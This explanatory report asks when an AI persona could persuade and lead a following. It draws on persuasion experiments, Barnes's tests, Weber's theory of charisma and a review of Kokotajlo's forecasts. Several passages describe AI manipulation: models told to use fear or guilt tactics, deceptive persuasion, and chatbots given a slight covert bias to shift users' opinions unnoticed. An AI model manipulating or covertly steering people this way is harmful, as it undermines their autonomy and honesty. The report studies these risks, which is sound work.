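# When could an AI persuade and lead a large following, and which of the risks are near-term or medium-term?

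## What would it mean for an AI to lead a following?

A large language model is an AI system that learns patterns from an enormous amount of text and then produces its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and hundreds of millions of people write to them every week (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Some chatbots also have an AI persona, which is a character with a stable name, voice and outlook that an AI system presents to people, whether a human or the AI directs it. Unlike an audience, which only watches or listens, a persona's following is a group of people who return to it, give weight to what it says and act on it.

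Whether an AI could gather a following and direct it by its own plan depends on several abilities. Discussions tend to conflate changing an opinion once, being trusted over time, having an audience, and directing what a group does, so evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. For example, an experiment on opinions doesn't show that anybody will come back to the AI later, and subscribers may not act when asked, even if there are many of them.

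### One persona, from a listener to a group

A hypothetical AI persona called Wren talks with people about renting, including leases, damp, deposits and whether the city should cap rents. A woman whose landlord has just raised her rent argues with Wren for a quarter of an hour and leaves more favourable to a rent cap. Wren has changed one person's opinion on one issue, and the change may not last. Hackenburg and colleagues ran text conversations of about that length (the median was 14 minutes) on British policy questions and asked many of the same people for their views again five to ten months later. The average effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9.

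Suppose she does come back, about a leaking window, then about her deposit, then about a quarrel with her sister. By spring she acts on Wren's advice without checking it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of risks in AI companionship, calls this parasocial trust, in which users come to treat a chatbot's judgements as reliable from one conversation to the next. One participant kept returning to a chatbot called Psychologist for guidance about a girl he liked. Memory seems to contribute a lot to this trust. The teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) could more easily experience a companion as the same entity over time when it still had access to their past exchanges.

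Trust of this kind need not change any opinion, but it can make later persuasion easier to attempt, a possibility that *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early analysis of AI persuasion, raises about companion apps. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Gausen, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, distinguishes persuading a user from encouraging the user to treat the system as a social partner. Gausen treats these as separate capabilities that often occur together, as when a system uses the rapport it has built with a user to persuade that user more effectively, and adds that influence can build up over repeated contact.

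Now Wren's operator opens a public channel, and forty thousand subscribers give Wren an audience. A human celebrity can reach that many people only by telling them all roughly the same thing, but a chatbot can also talk to each one privately and fit the message to that person. Reach alone counts for a good deal. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, so a mediocre message that everyone sees may achieve more than a brilliant one that few people read. But most of Wren's subscribers may scroll past its messages.

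In October Wren asks the subscribers in one district to come to the council's budget meeting. It tells some to speak and others to bring their rent letters, and three hundred people turn up. When the council postpones the vote, Wren changes the plan and calls them back two weeks later, and two hundred return. This is leadership in the sense used here because people act on the persona's requests, their actions fit together, and they keep following its direction when circumstances change.

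An AI that is good at changing minds may not be good at leading a following. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, but the versions of the AI that shifted attitudes most did not gain the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first experiment and not statistically significant in either. Attitudes moved mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who did, which political scientists would call mobilisation rather than persuasion. Wren's three hundred were probably in favour of a rent cap before they heard of Wren. A petition is a poor stand-in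 for the council meeting, though, because signing takes a minute and each person does it alone.

The four also don't have to come in the same order as in the story. An AI companion with one devoted user has trust but no audience, and an AI organiser can direct people without having changed their opinions.

### Chatbots, companions and agents

An AI companion is a chatbot that people build or use for an ongoing personal relationship. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) legally defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It excludes customer-service bots and video-game characters that talk only about the game. The boundary is less clear in practice, because people also turn general-purpose chatbots into companions by giving them a persona and a memory.

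An AI agent uses software tools to take actions towards a goal over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds in its glossary that agents do this "with little to no human oversight", and lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of such actions. As a chatbot, Wren explains a tenant's rights, and as a companion it remembers the leaking window and asks about it. As an agent, it could also find the date of the council meeting, write to the subscribers who live nearby and keep a list of who has promised to come.

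One system can be both a companion and an agent. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of twelve open-source projects, without running them, and interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. The companion projects used the same mechanisms as ordinary AI assistants: stored memory, timers that run the model while the user is away, and messages that the system sends unprompted. An assistant used these mechanisms to continue a task, whereas a companion might use them to write a diary entry about its afternoon or to message a silent user for the sake of the relationship.

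A persona is autonomous when the AI system chooses its messages and longer plans without a human deciding them step by step, even if somebody owns the account and pays the bills. If a tenants' organiser using the Wren persona picks the October meeting, decides on the appeal and has the model polish the wording, Wren is human-run, however lifelike it seems.

Many arrangements fall in between. The organiser might set the goal and a daily timer, then let the model decide whether to post, what to post, and to whom. Feng and colleagues found that, across their projects, the code created occasions to act and the model decided what to do with them. Some projects enforced a user's refusal of further contact in code, while others merely instructed the model to respect it, and the user could not tell from the conversation which method was in use.

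Although the interviewees had set the timers themselves and understood how they worked, they still experienced the agent's choices as its own. So a follower's sense that Wren has a will of its own is weak evidence that no human is in charge. The system's logs would be better evidence if they showed who picked the meeting and whether anyone approved the second call.

### Persuasion and manipulation

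Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that deceives people or exploits weaknesses in their judgement. In their research review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) place both in the wider category of influence, which also includes coercion. Persuasion works through a person's own decision-making, and the person can in principle resist it. Rational persuasion openly uses reasons and evidence, while manipulation is covert. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

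Some writers use "persuasion" only for honest influence, so the word's meaning varies between papers. Writers also disagree about whether persuasion has to be intentional. *Artificial Influence* counts any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, intended or not. It cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him of that.

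The definitions are clear enough but can be hard to apply. Suppose Wren tells a tenant that rents in her street have risen by 30% in two years, which is true, but leaves out that they fell sharply the year before that. Jones and Bergen cite the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no bright line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

Another difficulty is that experiments usually measure persuasion as a change on an opinion scale, and honest and dishonest arguments can produce equally large changes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tried to address this by measuring a model's use of manipulative tactics separately from its effect on people. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics such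 as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a model with the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive, and a control group read one-sided information cards. In the conversations about public policy, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the first model's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both models changed people's views more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the finance and health tasks, the manipulative instructions did make a difference on some measures. The team called its outcome "persuasive efficacy" because any given change of mind might have come from either honest or manipulative persuasion.

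Asking participants doesn't settle whether their conversation partner deceived them. In the experiments against expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the partner had lied.

### How to read a percentage-point effect

Most persuasion experiments report a percentage-point effect. Suppose researchers recruit twenty people and ask each to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree that the city should cap rents. They assign ten at random to talk with Wren about rent caps. The other ten, the control group, talk with a chatbot about holidays. Then all twenty answer the same question again.

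| Group | Average agreement before | Average agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with Wren about rent caps | 48 | 60 |
| Talked with a chatbot about holidays | 48 | 50 |

The effect is 60 − 50 = 10 percentage points. The average rose by 12 points among people who heard Wren's case, but it also rose by two among those who didn't, perhaps because a news story appeared that day or because answering a question twice makes people reconsider. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the control group shows what would have happened without the persuasion. With only ten people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap this size, so real experiments recruit thousands. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) also defines its effect as the difference in average opinion after the conversation.

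The ten-point effect is an average, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Wren might have left all ten listeners 10 points higher than they would otherwise have been, or left two of them 50 points higher and had no effect on the other eight. Researchers sometimes count conversions separately. In the comparison with expert humans, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. When the outcome is a yes or a no, each percentage point is one person in a hundred, so the 19.7-point effect on petitions means about twenty extra signers for every hundred people.

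The size of an effect also depends on the comparison. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion 2.94 points further than a written message did. That was 41% more than the message achieved, which implies that the conversation moved opinion about ten points compared with no persuasion at all.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A capability forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do and when. People can check it afterwards only if it has a date, a probability and a stated test of success. "AI will soon be able to lead the masses" has none of these. A much better forecast is "There is a 20% chance that by 31 December 2028 an autonomous AI persona will bring at least 1,000 people to a public event," though people could still disagree about whether the persona was autonomous. Reporters can count a crowd, but they can't see who chose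 the persona's messages, so the test should also name the records that would show this and who will judge them.

Small changes to a test can change whether AI out-persuades human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points in text conversation. When they held the AI to human typing speed and message length, its lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching disappeared. A forecast that AI would out-persuade experts in text by 2026 would therefore have come true, but not if it had specified equal speed and length. The persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, so the results don't cover persuasion by a friend or a pastor.

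Some projections look like forecasts but lack a date. The 2025 study of persuasion estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power as the largest model then available would be 1.59 points more persuasive. Turning that estimate into a forecast requires an assumption about when developers will train such a model.

A single outcome can't refute a forecast of 20%, so forecasters keep score over many questions. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if no such event happens by the end of 2028, and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if one does. Someone who answers 50% to every question averages 0.25.

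Some writers use "near-term" and "medium-term" to refer to calendar dates, and others use them to refer to the level of capability a risk requires, so a risk can be near-term in one sense but not the other.

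## What stages lie between a chatbot and an AI leader?

The published attempts to define stages between a chatbot and an AI leader mostly rank how strongly an AI could influence one person, but research on human leaders suggests that much of a leader's power has other sources.

### From salesman to mind control

An informal scale, written in a day for an online forum, ranks persuasive ability mainly by comparison with humans. The lowest level is subhuman persuasion, where a system can persuade people of some things, but not as well as a friend or a reasonably good salesman could. Such a system may be excellent at getting across a well-supported idea that someone has asked it to explain, yet be unable to persuade that person to go on a romantic weekend.

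To reach the ordinary human level, an AI has to be as persuasive as someone in your life who really wants something from you, or the best car salesman at the local dealership. Human persuaders are hard to match because they usually have something to trade. A salesman can offer a drive in a nice car, and an employer can offer a wage. Wren, the hypothetical persona that advises tenants, can offer only advice unless its operator gives it a budget.

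A system at the charismatic leader level persuades about as well as the most persuasive people in history, such as Steve Jobs, Hitler and Rasputin. To qualify, it must be able to give people goals completely different from the ones they would otherwise have had. For example, Wren would have to get a tenant to devote her life to the tenants' cause, not just persuade her to support a rent cap.

Superpersuasion, meaning persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the most persuasive humans, begins above this point. The next level, called "hypnotic", has two forms. The first is a super-personalised or super-numerous leader. It may be no better than a great human leader at persuading any one person, but it can persuade a great many people at once, choosing what each will find most convincing and steering them all towards the same goal. It reaches this level if the combined effect is much stronger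 than broadcasting or small-scale persuasion would achieve. The second is a truly hypnotic system, which could get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible or spooky, but could not make them do just anything.

That last limit disappears at the top of the scale, arbitrary behavioural control, where an AI could make a person perform any action the human body is capable of. For example, it could play a noise that makes the listener's arm move an inch to the left. The author would be very surprised if this were possible.

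The scale helps clarify what people disagree about when they argue over superpersuasion, but real systems are hard to place on it because persuasiveness depends on the task and the relationship. The AI models that out-argued competitive debaters on British policy were better than ordinary humans at that task, but they might still be worse than a tenant's sister at persuading the tenant to lend them £500. Nobody has measured how persuasive Rasputin was either, so there is no measurement of him to compare an AI with.

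A super-numerous leader also ranks above a charismatic one, even if its effect on each person is the same, because of its reach and its ability to coordinate.

### Barnes's three tests

The AI researcher Beth Barnes proposed more concrete tests in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). Each test describes a person, a kind of contact with an AI, and a state that the person has about a 50% chance of ending up in.

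In Barnes's test for highly competent persuasion, someone from a present-day industrialised society talks to an AI with a charismatic simulated avatar for as long as they want. The person knows beforehand that the AI has a simulated avatar, may deceive or manipulate them, and can fabricate convincing pictures and video. The AI can also cite fake sources. It passes if there is about a 50% chance that the person comes away trusting it more than other sources of information, and that for the next few days they would still choose to get information from it unless another system convincingly persuaded them otherwise.

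The other two tests are for what Barnes calls moderately competent persuasion. One is the companion bot, an AI persona that somebody tailors to a particular person, who can interact with it as much as they like. After some months, again with a probability of about 0.5, the person has formed an emotional bond with the persona and wants to keep interacting with it. The persona also affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever controls it can fully choose which opinions it conveys.

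The assistant bot is also tailored to one person, who can use it as much as they like, but Barnes gives no period of contact. It is very good at providing correct and relevant information for daily life when the person knows the right answer, and it generally sounds knowledgeable and wise. As a result, with a probability of about 0.5, the person turns to it for advice and expects it to be more reliable than their human friends on questions where they don't know the answer. They let it heavily filter the information that reaches them, for example by reading its personalised news summaries, and they become locked in to the product.

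The one half in the definition is a success rate. If a hundred people each had such a companion, about fifty would bond with it and be influenced by it. Barnes separately estimated when systems might pass the tests.

An app can have a million devoted users without passing Barnes's companion test. Those users chose the app and stayed, while people who found it dull left. The test instead starts with a person and then builds a companion for them. A companion that agrees with everything its user says might form a strong bond with them but have little effect on their opinions, so it would fail the part of the test about influence.

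Barnes points out that an AI doesn't have to persuade anyone permanently in one go, as long as it becomes the source they trust most and they come back before the effect wears off. The few days of trust required for "highly competent" persuasion may therefore matter more than they seem to. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured over several months would matter much less, because the person would talk to the AI again long before then.

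Each of the three tests involves one person and one AI, so a system could pass them all with millions of people who never meet, act together or know that the others exist. The best evidence on the rest of what a leader does comes from research on humans.

### How much of leadership is in the speech?

People can learn some of what makes a leader charismatic. *Computational Charisma* (Schuller, Amiriparian and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan for building AI systems that appear charismatic. It uses a psychological model that divides charisma into influence, which includes having a presence in a room and knowing how to lead a group, and affability, which includes making people feel comfortable. It also describes twelve tactics that leadership trainers teach. Nine are verbal, such as metaphors, anecdotes, rhetorical questions, expressions of moral conviction and saying aloud what the group already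 feels. The other three are an animated voice, facial expressions and gestures.

None of the verbal tactics looks difficult for a language model. Schuller and colleagues argue that a machine could also exploit the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain behaviour by character and overlook the situation. When speakers learn to use a charismatic voice, listeners perceive them as charismatic even though their personalities haven't changed. A developer could also reward a system whenever users treat it as charismatic, and it might then discover tactics that no human has used.

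Experiments suggest that charismatic speech can get people to work harder and contribute more to a group. In *Just Words?*, Antonakis, D'Adda and colleagues hired workers to sort mail and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions, as they explain in *Experiments on Charisma*. Workers who heard a charismatic speech produced about 17% more than those who heard a standard one, an effect comparable to that of strong financial incentives. The team then ran laboratory games in which players could pay into a common pot that benefited everyone, but each player earned more by holding back. Speeches with more charismatic elements raised contributions by up to 19%, though the effect seemed to depend on the social context.

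However, these people had already agreed to take part. The mail sorters had an employer and a task, and the speech made them work harder. That is closer to Wren getting its existing supporters to attend a meeting than to Wren finding new ones.

Charisma may also be much less effective through a screen. Schuller and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of how charismatic tactics affect performance, which found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations across four in-person results and 0.01 across six virtual ones. These are only ten results, and they concern human leaders, who can't talk separately with every follower as a chatbot can. Still, an AI persona is virtual by default, so evidence from in-person speeches may overstate what it could achieve with the same words.

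If a leader's words create a following, Hitler's speeches should show it clearly. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, collected data on his 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, which drew at least 4.5 million attendees in total. Over those years, the Nazi party's vote share rose from under 3% to a peak of more than 37% in July 1932. Contemporaries had few doubts that his speeches were the reason, and many regional governments had banned him from speaking.

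Hitler's campaign tended to send him to certain kinds of places, especially ones with many voters, so simply comparing the places he did and didn't visit would be misleading. Selb and Munzert therefore matched each visited area with an unvisited one that had been about as likely to get a visit, and compared how the vote changed in each. Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of the eligible electorate in either direction, and hardly any were statistically significant. Neither larger crowds nor repeated visits made a clear difference.

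The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. An emergency decree had cut the campaign to six days, and President Hindenburg, the front-runner, didn't campaign himself. Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. He lost, but his vote rose by more than two million from the first round, and some of that gain seems to have come from these appearances. Speeches may matter more when a campaign is short and the other side makes few of them.

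The study measures what each visit added to the party's other activities. If newspapers spread the effect of a speech evenly across the country, comparing places would miss it, although Selb and Munzert think this unlikely because the Nazis had poor access to the media before 1933. The study also doesn't show how much Hitler mattered to the party's own members, who put up the posters and ran the local branches. But its results make it unlikely that the party rose mainly because of his speeches' effect on nearby voters.

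### Followers, staff and results

The German sociologist Max Weber explained control over people largely in terms of the followers. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) defines it as the probability that a given group will obey a command with a given content, and distinguishes it from mere influence, such as that gained through skill in discussion. By this definition, an AI gains control when people do something because it told them to, so it could win every argument and still have no control over anyone.

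Weber thought authority could rest on legal rules, tradition, or charisma, which is devotion to one person's apparently exceptional qualities. Charisma depends on how followers regard the leader. Weber counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as a charismatic leader while allowing that he might have been a sophisticated swindler. So an AI persona wouldn't need any remarkable inner quality, or any inner life, as long as people treated it as though it had one.

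Later scholars disagree about how personal charisma is in Weber's theory. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues that charismatic authority comes more from followers' recognition than from the leader's magnetism, and that Weber thought so too. Barisione, in *Reviving Meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*, accepts that Weber's late lectures describe only personal charisma, but finds passages elsewhere in which it extends beyond the individual. Weber also mentions a charisma of office. If devotion can attach to an office, it could perhaps also attach to an AI persona and survive when the operator replaces the language model behind it, much as the authority of a bishop's office survives a change of bishop.

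Whether followers recognize a leader also depends on their circumstances. Weber writes that this recognition grows out of enthusiasm, or out of despair and hope. Rasputin's influence at the Russian court owed a lot to the imperial couple's belief that he could heal their son, and he would probably have had much less if the boy had been healthy. An AI can't create hardships such as a housing crisis, but it could find desperate people more easily than any preacher because it could talk to far more people.

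Another stage is building an organisation. Weber observed that directing a considerable number of people normally requires a staff who will reliably carry out the leader's orders. A charismatic leader's staff are disciples. The leader calls them because of their personal qualities, pays them no salary, and lives with them largely on gifts. A chatbot would need fewer disciples than a prophet did, since it can write to every subscriber itself, but it would still need people to open meeting halls, calm angry crowds and notice who had stopped attending.

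Finally, Weber expected charismatic leaders to lose their authority if they were unsuccessful for long, and above all if their followers got no benefit. In imperial China, a drought or flood could force the monarch to do public penance or even abdicate, because it showed that he lacked the required virtue. Wren would face a smaller version of this problem if the council rejected the rent cap three years running.

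On the other hand, an AI can deliver results every day. Each time Wren gets a tenant's deposit back or correctly explains a lease clause, the tenant has another reason to trust it. Barnes's assistant bot gains its influence the same way. The forum scale's author thinks an AI that ran a company or a government much better than people can might gain great power over them without being extraordinarily persuasive.

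### Six abilities and how to observe them

The table below divides leading a following into six abilities. The division is this report's own, though it draws on the forum scale, Barnes's tests and the research on charisma. The thresholds are judgement calls, and other reasonable people would set them higher or lower.

| Ability | Observable test | What a human operator could supply |
|---|---|---|
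| Persuading in one conversation | People assigned at random to talk with the AI end up closer to its position than a control group does | The goal and the evidence, but not thousands of separate conversations |
| Holding trust for months | Six months after people who had not sought out the AI receive access to it, half still consult it and take its advice over a friend's on questions they can't check | Stored memory and a service that stays online |
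| Keeping a consistent public persona | Over a year, the persona keeps its voice and its positions, or explains why it has changed them, even under hostile questioning | A written character, an archive of past posts and an editor |
| Reaching many people | At least 100,000 people, excluding automated accounts, read its messages in a month | Advertising, or an account that already has an audience |
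| Organising followers | Followers who receive a request at random carry it out far more often than followers who don't, and adjust when the plan changes | Paid staff, volunteers and premises |
| Planning over months | Logs show that the AI chose and revised the steps of a campaign for at least three months, and the campaign met a goal set in advance | All of it, but the persona is then human-run |

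The test for organising is Weber's probability of obedience, measured against a control group. In the earlier story, three hundred people came to the council's budget meeting after Wren asked them to. If 280 of them had been planning to go anyway, Wren's request would have brought only 20. If Wren had invited a random half of its subscribers in the district, the difference in turnout between the two halves would show how many people its request had brought, provided that those invited didn't pass the message on.

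The planning test follows a threshold Barnes used for AI systems whose alignment would largely decide how things go. One of her conditions was that they could make general plans across different domains of action over months, for example by automating 90% of a chief executive's job. Running a tenants' campaign for three months is much less demanding.

### Why the abilities may not arrive in this order

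The table runs roughly from what a chatbot does to what a leader does, but AI systems may not acquire the abilities in that order. A company with a popular account could hand it to an AI tomorrow, giving the AI an enormous audience before it had persuaded anybody. An AI agent could also organise the members of an existing union by sending reminders and filling rotas, without first having to persuade them, since they already trust the union and agree with its aims.

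One reason to expect persuasion to come before planning is that developers can get much more feedback on it. Barnes calculated that with $100 million, a developer could pay people $20 an hour for five million hours of chatting with a system and reporting their opinions afterwards. That is enough for 30 million ten-minute conversations, and the developer would learn from each one whether the persuasion worked. The developer can also start by having the system imitate skilled humans. Planning is harder to train because a six-month campaign gives only one result, and it is hard to tell which of a thousand decisions caused it.

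Barnes concluded that persuasion might need only short-horizon planning and so could arrive some years earlier than AI that plans strategically over long periods. The argument is weaker for trust that lasts for months, because a developer has to wait months to see whether it lasted. What people say right after a conversation is also an imperfect guide to what they believe, let alone to what they will do.

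The abilities depend on one another to some extent. Nobody can organise followers who never see the messages, and a persona that often contradicts itself will probably struggle to keep their trust. But a human operator can fill many of the gaps. Reach is the easiest to supply because it is for sale, and an operator can also write the persona's character, hire staff and decide the strategy. Trust is harder to supply because a bought audience has no particular reason to believe the persona.

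A human operator doesn't have time to talk privately with every follower. If each of Wren's forty thousand subscribers had one 14-minute conversation, the median length in Hackenburg's experiments, the total would be about 9,300 hours. That would take a single organiser four and a half years at forty hours a week, while a chatbot could do it in an afternoon. So a human who plans the campaign and an AI that does the talking could together build a following that neither could build alone, and the AI wouldn't have to plan anything beyond its next reply.

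Followers could also fill some gaps. If Wren asked its most devoted subscribers to book halls and chair meetings, it would gain an unpaid staff chosen for their zeal, much like the staff Weber described. But if the volunteers began deciding strategy among themselves and left Wren to announce it, Wren would no longer be autonomous and would become the movement's figurehead. A newcomer reading the channel might not notice the change.

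## What did earlier forecasters expect, and what happened?

Between 2020 and 2023, several people predicted how persuasive AI would become and what effects this would have, and some of the dates they gave have now passed. They predicted fairly well what chatbots could do and how many people would use them, but were much worse at predicting what governments, companies and political movements would do with the technology.

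### Slow progress and better defences

In November 2020, when GPT-3 was OpenAI's newest language model, Daniel Kokotajlo was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay he labelled speculation, he expected AI to become more persuasive gradually, while people's defences also improved. He thought society would get somewhat worse at working out what is true, but not dramatically worse.

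Some of the tools he had in mind already existed in weaker forms, such as recommendation algorithms and the focus groups and message tests that political campaigns use. Others were newer. A company could train a chatbot to hold the attention of millions of daily users, then retrain it to promote a government or an ideology. A "coach" would read the conversation so far and advise a human on what to say to the target next, so it could be useful even if it couldn't converse well itself.

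Kokotajlo thought persuasion might still gain an advantage over people's defences. A human persuader gets few chances to refine a complicated tactic, whereas an AI system could learn from millions of conversations with similar people. Language models had also made it cheap to measure a person's ideology, so developers could train systems to change it. Even modest gains would matter, because a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be valuable to any campaign. He expected the biggest ideologies to benefit most, since they would have the most money and data, leaving the world with fewer, stronger ideologies. He put a 5% chance on persuasion tools being a more important problem than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He wrote little about defences, except that people had learned to recognise older kinds of propaganda.

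*Persuasion Tools* gives no dates, so nobody can say when its predictions should have come true. Its main expectation, a slow and modest change, fits what people have been able to observe since better than the story Kokotajlo wrote nine months later, but it also committed him to much less.

### A story about 2026, written in 2021

*What 2026 looks like* (2021) is an imagined history. Kokotajlo wrote about 2022 first, then treated that as fact and asked what would plausibly happen in 2023, and so on to 2026. He fully expected real events to diverge from it quickly.

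In the story, AI propaganda is widespread by 2024. Russia and other states use language models to produce it cheaply. Political campaigns train models by rewarding content that, according to polls, pushes people towards a chosen opinion. Chatbots that once avoided controversial subjects now nudge users towards the views their developers prefer.

One earlier forecast expected the internet to split by 2026 into four territories, ruled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. In this scenario, the split happens partly because large models for censorship and propaganda are expensive, so small companies use Google's and accept the politics that come with them. Mormons, who want something different, set up a "Christian Coalition" with its own email program, social network and payment processor. Most people spend their time in one territory and adopt its opinions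 without noticing.

In the story, hundreds of millions of people also talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, mostly for help with everyday tasks, and many treat the chatbots as friends. This was a bold claim in 2021. In a note added the day after publishing, Kokotajlo cited an estimate of 10 million active chatbot users in China.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (early 2025), a reader graded 35 predictions from the first three years of the story.

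| Year of the prediction | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The published totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact numbers don't mean much. Still, the share of fully correct predictions fell from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024. Kokotajlo seemed to the grader to do better on technical matters than on social ones. He came close on the computing power of the largest training run up to 2024. One of his worst predictions was that chatbot growth would slow that year because companies had already won over most of the people who would enjoy them.

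Kokotajlo went through the story again in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*. Collier, the interviewer, found the story frighteningly accurate overall. Kokotajlo said his forecast of hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots had been too low, because billions now do. He gave no source for "billions", and Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of weekly users in the hundreds of millions, which would make the forecast about right.

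On propaganda, he told her, "I basically missed this." He thought some of it had happened, but much less than he had feared. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that otherwise praises the story highly, also lists the predicted rise in AI propaganda among the story's few errors.

### Where did the propaganda go?

Kokotajlo used to answer this question by saying that governments, companies and political parties had been slower to misuse the technology than he feared, but he told Collier he was no longer sure that was true. He also gives a political explanation. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to him openly left-wing and willing to influence public debate through content moderation. He assumed that within five years they would be using AI to do this, and that the right would build its own services in response. Instead, the practice became unfashionable, and some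 of the companies came out in support of Donald Trump. Elon Musk bought Twitter, and plenty of left-wing users stayed.

This explains the missing territories fairly well, because in the story partisan companies did much to create them. It doesn't explain a shortage of Russian propaganda, if there was one, because Silicon Valley's politics didn't stop Russia from using language models.

Collier suggested that people may be hard to persuade on their core political beliefs. The experiments with British adults don't contradict her, because they concerned particular policies and most of the effect faded within months. She also thinks partisan chatbots are harder to build than people expected. xAI has tried to make one of its chatbot Grok, but she thinks it has had limited success. Even Chinese models give much the same answers as Western ones on many contested questions, perhaps because they were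 trained on similar texts.

Kokotajlo replied that a competent propagandist would be less obvious and give a chatbot a very slight bias, which might change users' opinions over many conversations without making any single answer look strange. He doesn't believe companies are doing this. Nobody has blown the whistle, and a company would need a way to measure changes in each user's opinions before it could train a model to cause them.

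It is also hard to know how much AI propaganda there has been. Kokotajlo has "huge error bars" on the influence of automated accounts. It could be as large as he predicted without anyone realising, or negligible. Bot farm operators don't publish their results. Social media companies probably have useful data, but Collier points out that Twitter isn't sharing its own. Kokotajlo admits that he still reads Reddit comments to learn what ordinary people think, although he knows how vulnerable this makes him to bots.

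His admission of failure is therefore better supported for some parts of the forecast than for others. People would have noticed if American conservatives had moved to separate email and payment systems, but a covert campaign that shifted opinion by two points might leave no visible trace. A platform could test for such a campaign by hiding suspected bots from a random half of its users and then comparing the two groups' opinions, but outsiders can't run that test.

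One reader of the interview argued that the propaganda forecast had come true after all, citing flattering chatbots and recommendation systems that shape what people see. These may well matter, but Kokotajlo mostly described deliberate political persuasion, and a forecast can never fail if people can reinterpret it this freely afterward.

### What did Barnes's percentages mean?

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, written in late 2021, Beth Barnes argued that the kinds of persuasive AI she defined could be possible in five to ten years. That range runs roughly from the end of 2026 to the end of 2031, so it is only now beginning.

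She had several reasons for expecting them that soon. OpenAI's researchers already found it hard to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones. People had become attached to very weak systems, such as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA and the companion app Replika. She also guessed that most persuasion relies more on standard tactics and on faking empathy and group membership than on careful argument, and that language models should be good at both the tactics and the faking.

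Her main reason for doubt was that humans evolved among other humans who wanted to manipulate them, so there shouldn't be many easy tricks left. The CIA's MKUltra programme had looked for methods of mind control without much success. Ordinary political persuasion also seemed weak, since only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. But she noted that campaigns can have very little personal contact with each voter, while an AI companion wouldn't have that limit.

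Barnes then estimated the probability that each system would become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-horizon strategic planning, assuming that somebody spent about $100 million on that system on top of general progress in AI. The estimates were 15% for highly competent persuasion, 30% for the companion bot and 30% for the assistant bot.

A low figure can reflect doubts about persuasion or an expectation that planning AI will come soon. Suppose a companion bot that passes her test becomes possible in January 2027. The event she gave 30% to happens if planning AI takes until 2030, but not if it follows in June 2027. Someone who was certain that companion bots were coming, but saw a 70% chance that planning AI would arrive before the bots or within a year after them, would answer 30%. So would someone who thought planning AI was many decades away but gave companion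 bots only a 30% chance of working before then.

Barnes called her figures "very made-up numbers". They also don't cover whether anyone would spend the money or how many people would use the result. They can't be added together, because the same progress could produce all three systems. The chance of at least one of the systems is between 30% and 75%.

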